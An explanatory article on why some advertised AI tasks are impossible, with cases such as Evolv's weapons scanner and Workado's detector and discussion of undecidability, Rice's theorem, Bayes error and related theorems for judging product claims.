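# AI products that can never do their advertised task: why some tasks are impossible, and how to find out

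## What does it mean to say that an AI system can never do its task?

Some products sold as AI fail because they are badly built. Others fail because no system could do the advertised task, however good the engineering. The task may require an algorithm that cannot exist, information that the system never receives, or data that nobody can ever collect. The product may also claim to detect a trait that cannot be measured. The difference matters to anyone who buys, regulates or has to live with such a product, because more spending or a new version can help only if the task is possible.

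Evolv Technologies makes a walk-through weapons scanner called Express. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Evolv advertised that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items without anyone having to empty their pockets or bags, and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Over 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners when the FTC filed its complaint in November 2024. The complaint alleged that in October 2022 Express missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student at the school. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate went to 50%.

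A parent at that school might reasonably conclude that the scanner "does not work", which could mean several things. The machine might miss some weapons, or the officials might have chosen a poor setting. Evolv might have promised more than its evidence supported, as the FTC alleged. Or it might be that no scanner of this kind could ever do what the advertisement promised. One missed knife disproves the claim to detect "all weapons", but it does not show whether a better scanner would have caught it.

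### A taxonomy of failures

Much of the vocabulary for sorting such complaints comes from Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They objected that scholars and policymakers argue over whether AI systems are fair or explainable but skip the prior question of whether the systems do anything useful. To show how systems fail, they started from a repository of over 800 incidents crowdsourced by journalism professionals. They kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They divided the cases among themselves, tagged each with a cause of failure, met to merge and regroup the tags, and then repeated the process.

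The result was four families of failure. Impossible tasks are those that no AI could ever do. Engineering failures come from bad design, bad execution or a missing safety feature. Failures after deployment happen when a system meets conditions its builders had not planned for. In one year, for example, the Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches. Communication failures come from what sellers tell buyers. Amazon, for example, promoted its face-matching service to police with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%, and responded to criticism by saying that police should use 95% or 99%.

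The families of failure overlap. IBM's Watson is listed under both impossible tasks, because American health records are too fragmented for what IBM attempted in cancer care, and communication failures, because of how IBM sold it. Incidents that reached the press can show that a kind of failure happens, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

Raji and colleagues divide impossible tasks into two kinds. A task is conceptually impossible when the observable data have no plausible connection to what the system is supposed to predict. Their example is a 2020 paper from Harrisburg University that claimed to infer criminality from a face. A task is practically impossible when the connection might exist but the data needed to capture it do not. They give the example of software meant to predict crime, which would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur.

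In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) applies the category to products, defining "Impossible AI" as systems that purport to perform tasks that are "fundamentally unachievable". Sharma follows three examples through American politics: the analysis of emotion or personality, predictive policing, and the prediction of gender or sexuality. Sharma uses these examples provisionally because critics commonly cite them, but explicitly declines to settle whether any of them belongs in the category, and lists "which systems?" among the open questions. This leaves the definition without a procedure for applying it. Raji and colleagues had already warned that arguments for impossibility sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, and that critics may also need evidence of more ordinary failures.

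In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) apply the same two terms to research. They argue that careful statistics will do little for a study whose task is conceptually or practically impossible.

### Four grounds

A verdict of impossibility needs a reason, and there are four that can carry it.

In the strictest sense, an AI system can never do its task when no algorithm for that task exists. Some yes-or-no questions are undecidable, which means that no program can answer them correctly for every input. The standard example is whether an arbitrary computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Faster hardware or more training data cannot change this, because it follows from logic alone.

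A task is also impossible if the inputs lack the information it requires. If two situations that need different answers produce exactly the same input, a system that sees only that input cannot reliably get both right. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, calls this indistinguishability, which it explains as a loss of information. A transformation that maps different causes onto the same data loses information, and more of the same data cannot restore it.

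Other tasks are impossible because their target is not a valid, measurable trait. The usual example is "criminality" as a trait visible in a person's face. Courts record convictions, which depend on laws, policing and luck as well as conduct, so a system that learned to predict convictions would not have measured an inner disposition to crime. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures the trait it is said to measure. Olteanu and colleagues call the inference from looks to character a category error.

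Finally, the data needed may be impossible to collect. Victims do not report every crime, and police find more crime in the places where they look for it. Raji and colleagues conclude that the accurate crime data needed for prediction "does not and will never exist".

These four do not exactly match the split from 2022. Conceptual impossibility covers invalid targets and some cases of missing information, and Sharma's examples show why it helps to separate the two. Sharma regards criminality as an invalid construct, so the objection to a product that claims to detect it is that there is nothing to detect. Sharma regards sexuality as a real aspect of a person that nobody can read off facial features, which is an empirical claim that evidence could in principle overturn.

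Practical impossibility is a broader category than impossibility for lack of data. Raji and colleagues allow that a task can be practically impossible for some developers and possible for others, and they count the state of American health records as a cause. But a government could reform those records, so their current state doesn't make a task impossible in the sense that no system could ever do it. A task that needs data on crimes nobody recorded is impossible in that sense.

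The 2022 split has no separate category for tasks that no algorithm can do or for tasks where information is missing, so Brcic and Yampolskiy are a better source for those. They sort impossibility theorems by mechanism into five groups. "Deduction" holds the undecidability results, and "indistinguishability" holds the results about lost information. "Induction" concerns the many hypotheses that fit any finite experience. "Trade-offs" are sets of goals that no system can reach together, and "intractability" covers problems that would take too much time or memory. A trade-off theorem can show that an advertisement promises two incompatible things. Intractability is usually a weaker objection, because a tool that is impractical on the worst inputs may be quick on the inputs customers have. The survey's table marks several entries as unproven or not rigorously proven, and Brcic and Yampolskiy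 found that some theorems are too specific, or assume too much, to apply widely.

### Failures that resemble impossibility

Many products fail even though none of these grounds applies. In 2011 Idaho tried to build a formula for setting Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Raji and colleagues quote the legal director of the state's American Civil Liberties Union, who said that the builders had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of entry errors and data that made no sense. This was bad engineering, because somebody could have built a better formula with sound records.

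A task can also be unsolved without being impossible. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese into English as accurately as a human. Outside researchers soon found that the claim failed when judges saw whole documents or compared the system with expert translators. This was enough to refute the claim about the 2018 system, but it didn't show that every later system would fall short too.

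Some products do not contain the advertised AI. ScaleFactor, a startup, told small businesses that its software could replace their accountants. Former employees said that dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle charges that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". Cases like these are about honesty, so a regulator does not have to decide whether anyone could build the advertised product.

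One way to tell these apart is to ask what the product would need in order to work. Cleaner data or a competent team would fix an engineering failure. An unsolved task needs a new idea or a bigger model, and a sham needs someone to build the product. If the task is impossible, the only remedy is to change the claim. A long record of failure is therefore weak evidence of impossibility on its own, and people have declared some tasks impossible too early.

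### Taking an advertised claim apart

Slogans are hard to test because they leave out most of what a test needs. A testable claim states the system's input, what the system is supposed to find out from it, which people or things it covers, and how often it errs. It also makes clear whether the seller means "always" or "usually".

A product can fail simply because it is used on a different population from the one its model learned. Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. Its accuracy on non-academic AI text was about 53%.

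An unclear target is even worse, because then nobody can say what counts as an error. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, describes this problem in the Department of Energy's security screening. Of the first 2,000 employees polygraphed, 85 showed a significant response, and examiners cleared all of them after they admitted to minor infractions. Officials had told the review committee that the program was meant to find serious breaches, which would make these 85 false alarms, but examiners seemed to count them as successes. If minor infractions are the target, however, the test missed every employee who had committed one and passed. The committee had heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a clearance has committed at least one.

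In Evolv's claim, the inputs are low-frequency electromagnetic fields, which register the size, shape and composition of concealed objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The target is weapons, and the population is everybody who walks through, whatever they are carrying. The promised error rate is zero for weapons, and harmless items are supposed to pass.

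A scanner that sounds the alarm for every visitor detects all weapons, but no scanner can detect all weapons and also ignore everything harmless, because whether a knife is a weapon depends partly on what its owner means to do with it. Suppose two people carry the same model of pocket knife, one for opening boxes and one for a fight. The scanner detects the same size, shape and metal in both cases, so it must stop both people or let both through, and either way it is wrong about one of them. New York's police found 12 knives when they tried Evolv scanners in the subway in the summer of 2024. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police declined to say whether these were illegal blades or tools that riders may carry.

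The claim with "always" in it is therefore impossible to meet, because the inputs lack the information. (The FTC did not argue this and did not need to.) The same argument does not rule out a claim with "usually" in it. A single pair of identical knives refutes "always", but "usually" can still be true if such pairs are uncommon among the people who pass through. Whether Express meets this weaker claim has to be measured, at a stated setting and with stated error rates.

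Evolv has moved in this direction. When it introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, it told customers that some knives would still get through, false alarms would increase, and they might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. A scanner can do what the revised claim says, but the claim comes much closer to describing an ordinary metal detector.

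Some impossible tasks can become possible if the system only has to succeed usually, rather than always. For example, a program that faces an undecidable question can answer the inputs it can handle and abstain (decline to answer) on the rest. This doesn't help a detector of a trait that does not exist, because there is no right answer for it to give.

### Counting the errors

"Usually" should be stated as a number, but an accuracy figure can mislead even when it is correct. In a hypothetical example from the National Research Council, 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, take a polygraph test that is more accurate than the research gives reason to expect. The examiners set the threshold low enough to catch 8 of the 10 spies.

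| Test result | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the thing to be detected is present, here 10 spies among 10,000 employees, or 0.1%. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the test wrongly flags, here 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 16%. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alarms that are right, here 8 of 1,606, or about 0.5%. An investigator who checks everyone who failed will therefore check about 200 people for each spy found.

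How can a test that catches 80% of spies be wrong in 99.5% of its alarms? Because there are so few spies to catch. Write *s* for the share of true cases that the test catches, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. Then

PPV = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. But if 10,000 criminal suspects take the same test and half of them are guilty, 4,000 of its 4,800 alarms are correct, a PPV of 83%.

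With a stricter threshold for failing someone, fewer loyal employees fail and more spies pass. In the council's second version, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. This version classifies over 99.5% of people correctly, while passing everyone without testing them would be correct for 99.9%.

Statisticians use the AUC, or area under the curve, to compare tests independently of the choice of threshold. They move the threshold from strict to lax and plot the share of true cases caught against the false positive rate. The area under that curve equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The imaginary polygraph has an AUC of 0.90 at both thresholds and in both populations. A test with a high AUC can still have a PPV of half a percent, so a seller who quotes only the AUC has told a buyer little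 about what share of the alarms will be correct.

Published figures often don't distinguish between these measures. An FTC official said that Workado's detector "did no better than a coin toss", based on the 53% figure. That comparison is fair if the figure covers human and machine writing in equal parts. But the agency's legal analysis applies the figure to AI-generated text, and a detector that caught 53% of AI text while almost never flagging human writing would be far better than a coin toss. Judging the detector therefore also requires its false positive rate, which is missing.

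Reports of the subway trial disagreed more starkly, though they used the same counts. In a month, 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives and found the 12 knives. The police reported a false positive rate of 4.29%, which is 118 divided by all scans. An article from Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College in New York, put the rate at 90%, which is 118 divided by the 130 alarms. The police figure is close to the standard false positive rate. The Roosevelt House figure is the share of alarms that were wrong, and it implies a PPV of about 9%, or less if some of the knives were permitted tools. Neither figure measures how many weapons the scanners missed, since finding that out would have required searching the riders who set off no alarm.

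## Which guarantees can no program give?

Logic alone can sometimes disprove a claim that a product always works. This mostly applies to software that checks other software, such as virus scanners, bug finders, and tools that certify programs or AI systems as safe. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case.

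### The halting problem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever. One program searches for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is larger than 2, and stops when it finds some. It runs forever, but mathematicians took over 350 years to prove this, because it amounts to Fermat's Last Theorem. Running a program can show that it stops but not that it runs forever, since a program still going after a year might stop the next day. A halting checker would have to read the text of any program, together with its input, and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether the program stops.

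Suppose somebody has written such a checker, and call it H. We can then use H to build another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P as its input and works as follows:

1. Contrary runs H to find out whether P would stop if P received its own text as input.
2. If H outputs "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.

(Giving a program its own text is unusual but harmless. Anyone can run a word counter on the file that contains the word counter.)

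Suppose we run Contrary on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, Contrary loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. H has to output one or the other, so it gets this case wrong, and no perfect checker exists. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it applies equally to a neural network or to a program written a hundred years from now.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after a table that lists all programs down the side and their texts along the top. Each cell shows whether the row's program stops on the column's text. The table below covers three made-up programs.

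| | Text of program 1 | Text of program 2 | Text of program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **stops** | runs forever | stops |
| Program 2 | stops | **stops** | runs forever |
| Program 3 | runs forever | stops | **runs forever** |
| Contrary | runs forever | runs forever | stops |

Contrary does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from every program in the list in at least one place. If H existed, Contrary would be a program missing from the list of all programs, which is a contradiction.

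Real computers have finite memory, which makes halting decidable in principle. A machine with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, and once it returns to an earlier state it will loop forever. But 300 bits already give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Time limits don't help much either. Running a program for *T* steps shows whether it stops within *T* steps, but *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that there is no general shortcut. Any checker that never gives a wrong answer will, on some program, either need almost the full *T* steps or output "don't know".

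### From halting to everything programs do

Few customers want a halting checker, but in 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. A property of a program is semantic if it concerns the program's behavior, such as whether it always stops. Whether the program's text contains a certain command is syntactic and easy to check. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs.

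Suppose a company sells a tool that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever erase the user's files. You could use that tool to find out whether any program P stops on a given input. You could write a wrapper that first simulates P on that input in a sealed-off part of memory, where P can't touch any file, and then erases the user's files. The wrapper erases the files exactly when P stops, so the tool's answer about the wrapper also tells you whether P stops. No program can tell that for every P and every input, so the tool cannot exist.

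This limit applies to software advertised as a tool that "finds every bug", provided that "bug" has a definite meaning such as "the program can crash". It also applies to a service that offers to certify any software as safe against a list of forbidden actions.

This limit also applies to certifying AI agents that write and run their own code. Such an agent can carry out any program, so a certifier that promised a correct verdict on every possible agent would have to decide how arbitrary programs behave. A single pass through a trained neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so it always stops, and proofs about its output are possible in principle.

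Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular program never erases a file. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from such theorems that there can be no 100% guarantees for security. This is too strong if it means that nobody can guarantee anything about a program.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, an early computer virus researcher, applied the diagonal argument to virus detection. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a detector D correctly sorts all programs into viruses and non-viruses. Cohen described a program that contains D and runs it on the program's own text. If D reports a virus, the program does nothing, so D has raised a false alarm. If D reports no virus, the program infects other programs,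 so D has missed a virus.

Adding this one program to D's list of known viruses doesn't fix the problem, because the result is a new detector, D′, and somebody can write the same program again with D′ inside it. Attackers can get much the same effect in practice by buying a commercial scanner and testing their code on it before they release it.

Cohen's proof shows that no scanner can detect every virus without ever flagging a harmless program. A scanner can detect every virus if it blocks everything. The proof doesn't establish how often scanners err in practice, because it only constructs, for each detector, one program that the detector gets wrong. A scanner that failed only on such programs would be the best ever sold. Testing is the only way to check a company's claim that its scanner stops 99.9% of the malware now in circulation.

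### Three ways out

Companies do sell useful tools for checking programs, and the tools get around Rice's theorem by giving up part of the impossible promise.

Designers of program analyzers can allow false alarms. Suppose an analyzer looks for divisions by zero but tracks only which variables could be zero. It can't determine that *y*² + 1 is never zero for an ordinary number *y*, so it raises an alarm when a program divides by it. The programmer wastes some time, but if the analyzer raises no alarm about a program, that program never divides by zero. Designers can also accept missed faults in return for alarms that are always right.

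A checker that can output "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know" can be right every time it outputs "safe" or "unsafe". A program that always outputs "don't know" also meets this standard, so a buyer needs to ask how often the tool outputs "don't know" on the buyer's own programs.

Or they can limit the guarantee to certain programs. For example, programs written in a language without open-ended loops always stop. The narrowest option is to prove something about a single program.

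A large recent example combines the last two. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, worked with Theorem. Claude wrote formal proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries, and in the process found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

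Language models make things up, but a program can check any formal proof they write. A formal proof is a finite list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so the checker can go through it line by line and is certain to finish. The search for a proof has no such guarantee. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it therefore doesn't matter if the model hallucinates nonsense, since the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again. The checker is a small amount of code that people have verified separately. If a model such as Claude fails to prove that a library is correct, the library may have a bug or the proof may just be hard to find, so the failure doesn't show which is true.

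EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the proofs. The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are small test programs that pass an input to a library. Engineers had written these for fuzz testing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. Each proof shows that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never have covered them all.

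But the proofs hold only for a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. They don't cover larger inputs or applications that call the same libraries in other ways. Not crashing is also a modest property, since an image library can run without crashing and still get all the colors wrong. Anthropic can fairly claim that these 239 test programs will not crash under the stated conditions. The proofs don't justify advertising the 123 libraries as free of bugs, and Rice's theorem rules out a service that settles the security of any program sent in.

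### Accurate, trusted and as good as a human

How much does a checker lose by abstaining? Panigrahy and Sharan, in a paper published in its final form in 2026, show that it must sometimes abstain where a person could give the answer with a short proof. Their theorem depends heavily on three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. On every problem it either answers correctly or abstains.
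- A system is *trusted* by a group of people if those people assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. The proof is easiest for a system A that uses no randomness and always finishes. A takes a program and outputs "well-behaved" (the program always stops), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Let G be a program that runs A on G's own text. If A outputs "well-behaved", G loops forever. Otherwise, G stops immediately.

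Suppose A is accurate. Then it cannot output "well-behaved", because G would loop and the claim would be false. It cannot output "not well-behaved" either, because G would stop. So A outputs "don't know", and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to conclude that G is well-behaved, even though A can't give that answer.

The person's only advantage here is that G does not contain the person. A second machine, B, built to assume that A is accurate, could certify G just as a person does, though B would fail on a different program that contains B. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used related theorems to argue that people have some insight that machines lack, and critics replied that humans can't be certain of their own soundness either. Panigrahy and Sharan say explicitly that they are not making the Lucas–Penrose argument. The word "provably" also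 needs a qualification, because the human proof assumes that A is accurate and is worthless if it isn't.

The theorem survives several changes. It covers systems that involve chance, and it covers planning as well as program checking. It also covers checking whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, as long as A always finishes and does not enter such states itself. Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with calibration, which lets the system give probabilities that are off by up to 0.25. Even then there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99%, on which the system always abstains. (Some theorems about hallucination in language models rest on similar arguments.)

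A company that sells a code verifier as never wrong, fully reliable *and* able to settle whatever a human expert can prove has therefore promised too much. It could still sell a verifier that is never wrong but sometimes abstains, or even one that beats every expert on the programs customers write. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that their results concern the worst case, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

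### Networks that exist but that nobody can compute

All of this concerns programs that judge programs. Most AI products do something else, such as turning a scanner's signals into a picture, and they use a neural network that a training algorithm computes from data. Mathematicians have proved that neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so a good network exists. However, *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) proves that training can fail to find it.

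They studied the problem of recovering an image from too few measurements, as in a fast MRI scan. In symbols, y = Ax + e, where x is the image, A describes the scanner, e is noise and y is what the scanner records. There are fewer measurements than unknowns, so many images fit. A standard remedy is to pick the x that minimizes an expression such as

λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂.

The first term is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x, multiplied by a constant λ, and it favors images that a few numbers can describe. The second term measures how badly the image fits the data. Colbrook and colleagues asked whether an algorithm can compute a network that takes y and returns the minimizing x. The algorithm may look up A and the training data to any finite number of digits.

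The answer depends on the accuracy required. For every whole number K from 3 upward, there are families of such problems, well-behaved by the usual numerical standards, for which accurate networks exist but:

- no training algorithm can guarantee K correct digits, and one that uses chance cannot do it with a probability above 1/2;
- some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but no limit on the amount of training data is enough for it;
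- some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits from a single training sample.

A toy problem shows how this can happen. The task is to find the numbers x₁ and x₂ that make |x₁| + |x₂| as small as possible while a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, where a₁ and a₂ are close to 1. The sum is smallest when only the variable with the larger coefficient is nonzero, so the solution is (1/a₁, 0) if a₁ is larger and (0, 1/a₂) if a₂ is larger. If the coefficients are equal, both points are solutions, and so is every point on the line segment between them.

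Suppose an algorithm reads the digits of a₁ and a₂ one by one, and they agree as far as it has read. It can't wait forever for a difference, because the coefficients may be equal. At some point it has to give an answer, and the next digits may then make either coefficient the larger one. The two solutions are about 1.4 apart, so whatever the algorithm answers, it can be off by 0.7 or more. For any particular a₁ and a₂, there is a network that always outputs the right pair, but no procedure can reliably find it.

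Colbrook and colleagues add that their result would hold even for an imaginary machine that could solve the halting problem. More computing power would not help in the toy problem either, because the algorithm lacks the rest of the digits. The result is therefore closely related to the impossibilities that come from missing information.

Colbrook's lecture slides, *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, report a test of the theorem using networks of two designs trained on 8,000 samples. On a problem with a barrier at 0.001, the errors were 0.0030 for one design and 0.0026 for the other. Increasing the precision of the data from 10 to 30 binary digits did not change either figure. Both errors were below 0.01, as the theorem allows.

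The theorem disproves the claim that because a good network exists, enough training will reach any accuracy you like. AI for medical imaging is still possible. Colbrook and colleagues prove that if the scanner samples the image in a suitable way, as is typical in MRI, an algorithm can compute networks that are both accurate and stable, meaning that small disturbances in the input cause only small changes in the output. The size of K also matters, because a radiologist would not need the tenth digit. A critic of a particular product would have to show that its problem belongs to one of the bad families and that the unreachable digits matter to the patient. The University of Cambridge announced the result with the statement that "AI generally suffers from inherent limitations", which is much broader than the theorem.

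A companion paper, *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021), covers image classifiers and other systems that assign labels. It shows that for many simple classification problems, training a common type of network with a fixed architecture gives a network that is either inaccurate or unstable. Accurate and stable networks exist for the same problems, but their size has to vary. A seller who trains one fixed design until it is accurate therefore can't infer that it is also stable.

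### Can the law ask for the impossible?

A law that demanded mathematically impossible guarantees would ban every product. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, examine whether the European Union's law on AI could do this. They distinguish two types of failure. In a Type 1 failure, every algorithm gets some instance of the problem wrong. In a Type 2 failure, a correct solver may exist, but no learning algorithm can always find it from data. The networks that nobody can compute are examples of Type 2 failure.

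Type 1 failures are very common if one takes the mathematics literally. Boche and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a classification exactly if two of its classes come arbitrarily close to each other. For example, a program that must report "fever" at 38 degrees or more, and that reads the digits 37.9999 and so on, can never determine whether a digit other than 9 will follow. Letting the program answer "don't know" usually does not remove the problem, because the border between "fever" and "don't know" is just as hard to locate exactly. They also prove a Type 2 result, that for every learning algorithm there is some network whose behavior the algorithm cannot exactly reconstruct, whichever examples it gets.

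Boche and colleagues conclude that legal requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation "may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware". This conclusion depends on reading those requirements as demanding provably correct results, which they admit is a strict notion of trustworthiness. A digital thermometer would also fail that standard. The European Commission's 2021 outline of the law, which Colbrook quotes, asked for a "high level of robustness, security and accuracy", and a product can reach a high level while still making errors.

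Boche and colleagues prove that rounding the inputs removes both types of failure. If the thermometer displays one decimal place and the rule applies to the displayed number, there are only finitely many possible inputs, so a lookup table can classify all of them correctly. But they also prove that if the original problem was not computable, no algorithm can decide for which inputs the rounded version gives the same answer as the original. A company can therefore guarantee that its classifier follows a stated rule on every digital image, but no program can certify that the rule matches the physical world in every borderline case.

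### Systems that no amount of data reveals

In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2026) studied when more data, the usual remedy for a model's bad predictions, doesn't help with systems that change over time, such as ocean currents or a swinging pendulum. At each step, a rule F, unknown to the learner, turns the current state x into the next state F(x). The learner can see any number of pairs of successive states.

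The task is to find what stays constant, what oscillates and what dies away in the system's behavior. The tool for this is the Koopman operator, which takes any quantity *g* that one could measure, such as temperature, and gives its value one step later, *g*(F(x)). This operator is linear even if F is complicated, so one can look for quantities that it multiplies by a fixed number λ at every step. Such a quantity is constant if λ is 1, decays if the size of λ is below 1, and can oscillate if λ is a complex number. The spectrum that the learner has to find is the set of these numbers, including those that fit only approximately but to any desired precision.

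Colbrook and colleagues constructed systems that defeat every learner. They did so within two ordinary-looking classes, one of continuous, reversible motions on a disk that preserve area, and one of smooth, reversible motions on a line segment. In either class, no sequence of algorithms gets closer and closer to the right spectrum for all systems as the data grow. If the algorithms use chance, one cannot guarantee a probability of success above 50%. (This is the probability that learning converges to the truth at all. It does not mean that half of the forecasts will be wrong.)

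They trace the failures to two causes. On the disk, the learner cannot tell when it has enough data. The average of a measured quantity over time eventually settles, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly, and no rule for when to stop collecting data works for all systems. On the line segment, the learner cannot reliably distinguish temporary behavior from lasting behavior.

Knowing something about the system in advance can remove both obstacles. Colbrook and colleagues have an algorithm that always converges and gives error bounds along the way, provided the system preserves area or volume and the learner knows a limit on how far apart F can send two nearby states. Without that limit, learning may still be possible in stages, for instance by letting first the number of observations and then the number of measured quantities grow without end. No finite dataset completes even the first stage,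 so this is of little use to a customer.

These results rule out software that can learn the long-term behavior of *any* system from enough data, but they don't rule out forecasts for a particular system over a stated period. Colbrook and colleagues made such forecasts for Arctic sea ice, using monthly satellite data since 1979. Many of the patterns that a standard method found in these data were spurious, but the error bounds identified 17 reliable ones. In tests on the years 2012 to 2020, their method predicted which areas would be open water more accurately than both IceNet, a deep learning model, and a leading European physical model, for all forecasts more than one month ahead. It trained in under a second on a laptop, while IceNet needed more than a day on a graphics processor.

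## What can no amount of training data fix?

Training data helps a system find the best rule for turning its inputs into answers. Once the system has found that rule, more data of the same kind won't help. Even the best rule makes errors if the inputs don't determine the answer, as with the pocket knives that look the same to a weapons scanner. Statisticians can sometimes calculate how many errors are unavoidable, and a buyer can compare that number with the advertisement.

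### The lowest possible error

A hypothetical sensor is supposed to tell sound machine parts from cracked ones. Half of the parts are cracked, and the sensor gives one of three readings.

| Reading | Share of sound parts | Share of cracked parts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 60% | 10% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 60% |

The best rule is to answer "sound" for a low reading and "cracked" for a high one, and to guess when the reading is medium. This rule is right for 75% of sound parts (60% plus half of 30%) and 75% of cracked parts. Someone who had examined a billion parts could do no better with this sensor, because they would learn only what is already in the table. The remaining 25% is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any predictor can reach from the given inputs.

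The Bayes error depends on how much the two columns overlap. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much they differ, from 0 (the columns are identical) to 1 (no reading occurs in both). It is half the sum of the differences in each row, ignoring their signs. Here that is (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5.

Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, derives the exact relationship. Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of two equally common classes that produce the input x. The best rule always picks the class with the larger share, so it is wrong about the smaller one, and its error is half the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all inputs. The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half their difference, and p and q each add up to 1. It follows that

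Bayes error = (1 − TV) / 2, and best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

A TV of 0.5 therefore caps accuracy at 75%. A seller who advertises 98% accuracy on two equally common classes implies a TV of at least 0.96, meaning the two classes hardly ever produce the same input. (Researchers have used this formula to bound the accuracy of detectors of AI-written text.) If one class is more common than the other, the shares have to reflect that, and always naming the more common class already gives accuracy above 50%.

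Nobody has a table like the one above for photographs or recordings, and Nielsen notes that the Bayes error is often too hard to calculate exactly. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) proposes a way to estimate it from labeled examples and proves that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of examples grows. Human performance can also help. *Refined Statistical Bounds for Classification Error Mismatches with Constrained Bayes Error* (2024) points out that people often get fewer than 1% of words wrong when they transcribe speech, so the Bayes error of speech recognition must be even lower.

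If one person or machine does a task well, that proves the inputs contain the answer, but failure by every system so far doesn't prove they lack it, because there may be a better rule that nobody has found yet. The Bayes error also depends on which inputs are used. An ultrasound scan of the same machine parts, for example, might reveal nearly every crack.

### Predicting the lottery

In the extreme case, TV is 0 and the inputs contain no information about the answer. Lotteries are designed to work this way. The Conversation's *Are Powerball drawings and Quick Pick numbers really random?* describes Powerball, an American lottery in which players try to match five white balls drawn from a container of 69 and one red ball drawn from a container of 26. If the draws are fair and independent, every combination is equally likely whatever came up before, so even a record of a million past draws doesn't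 help predict the next one.

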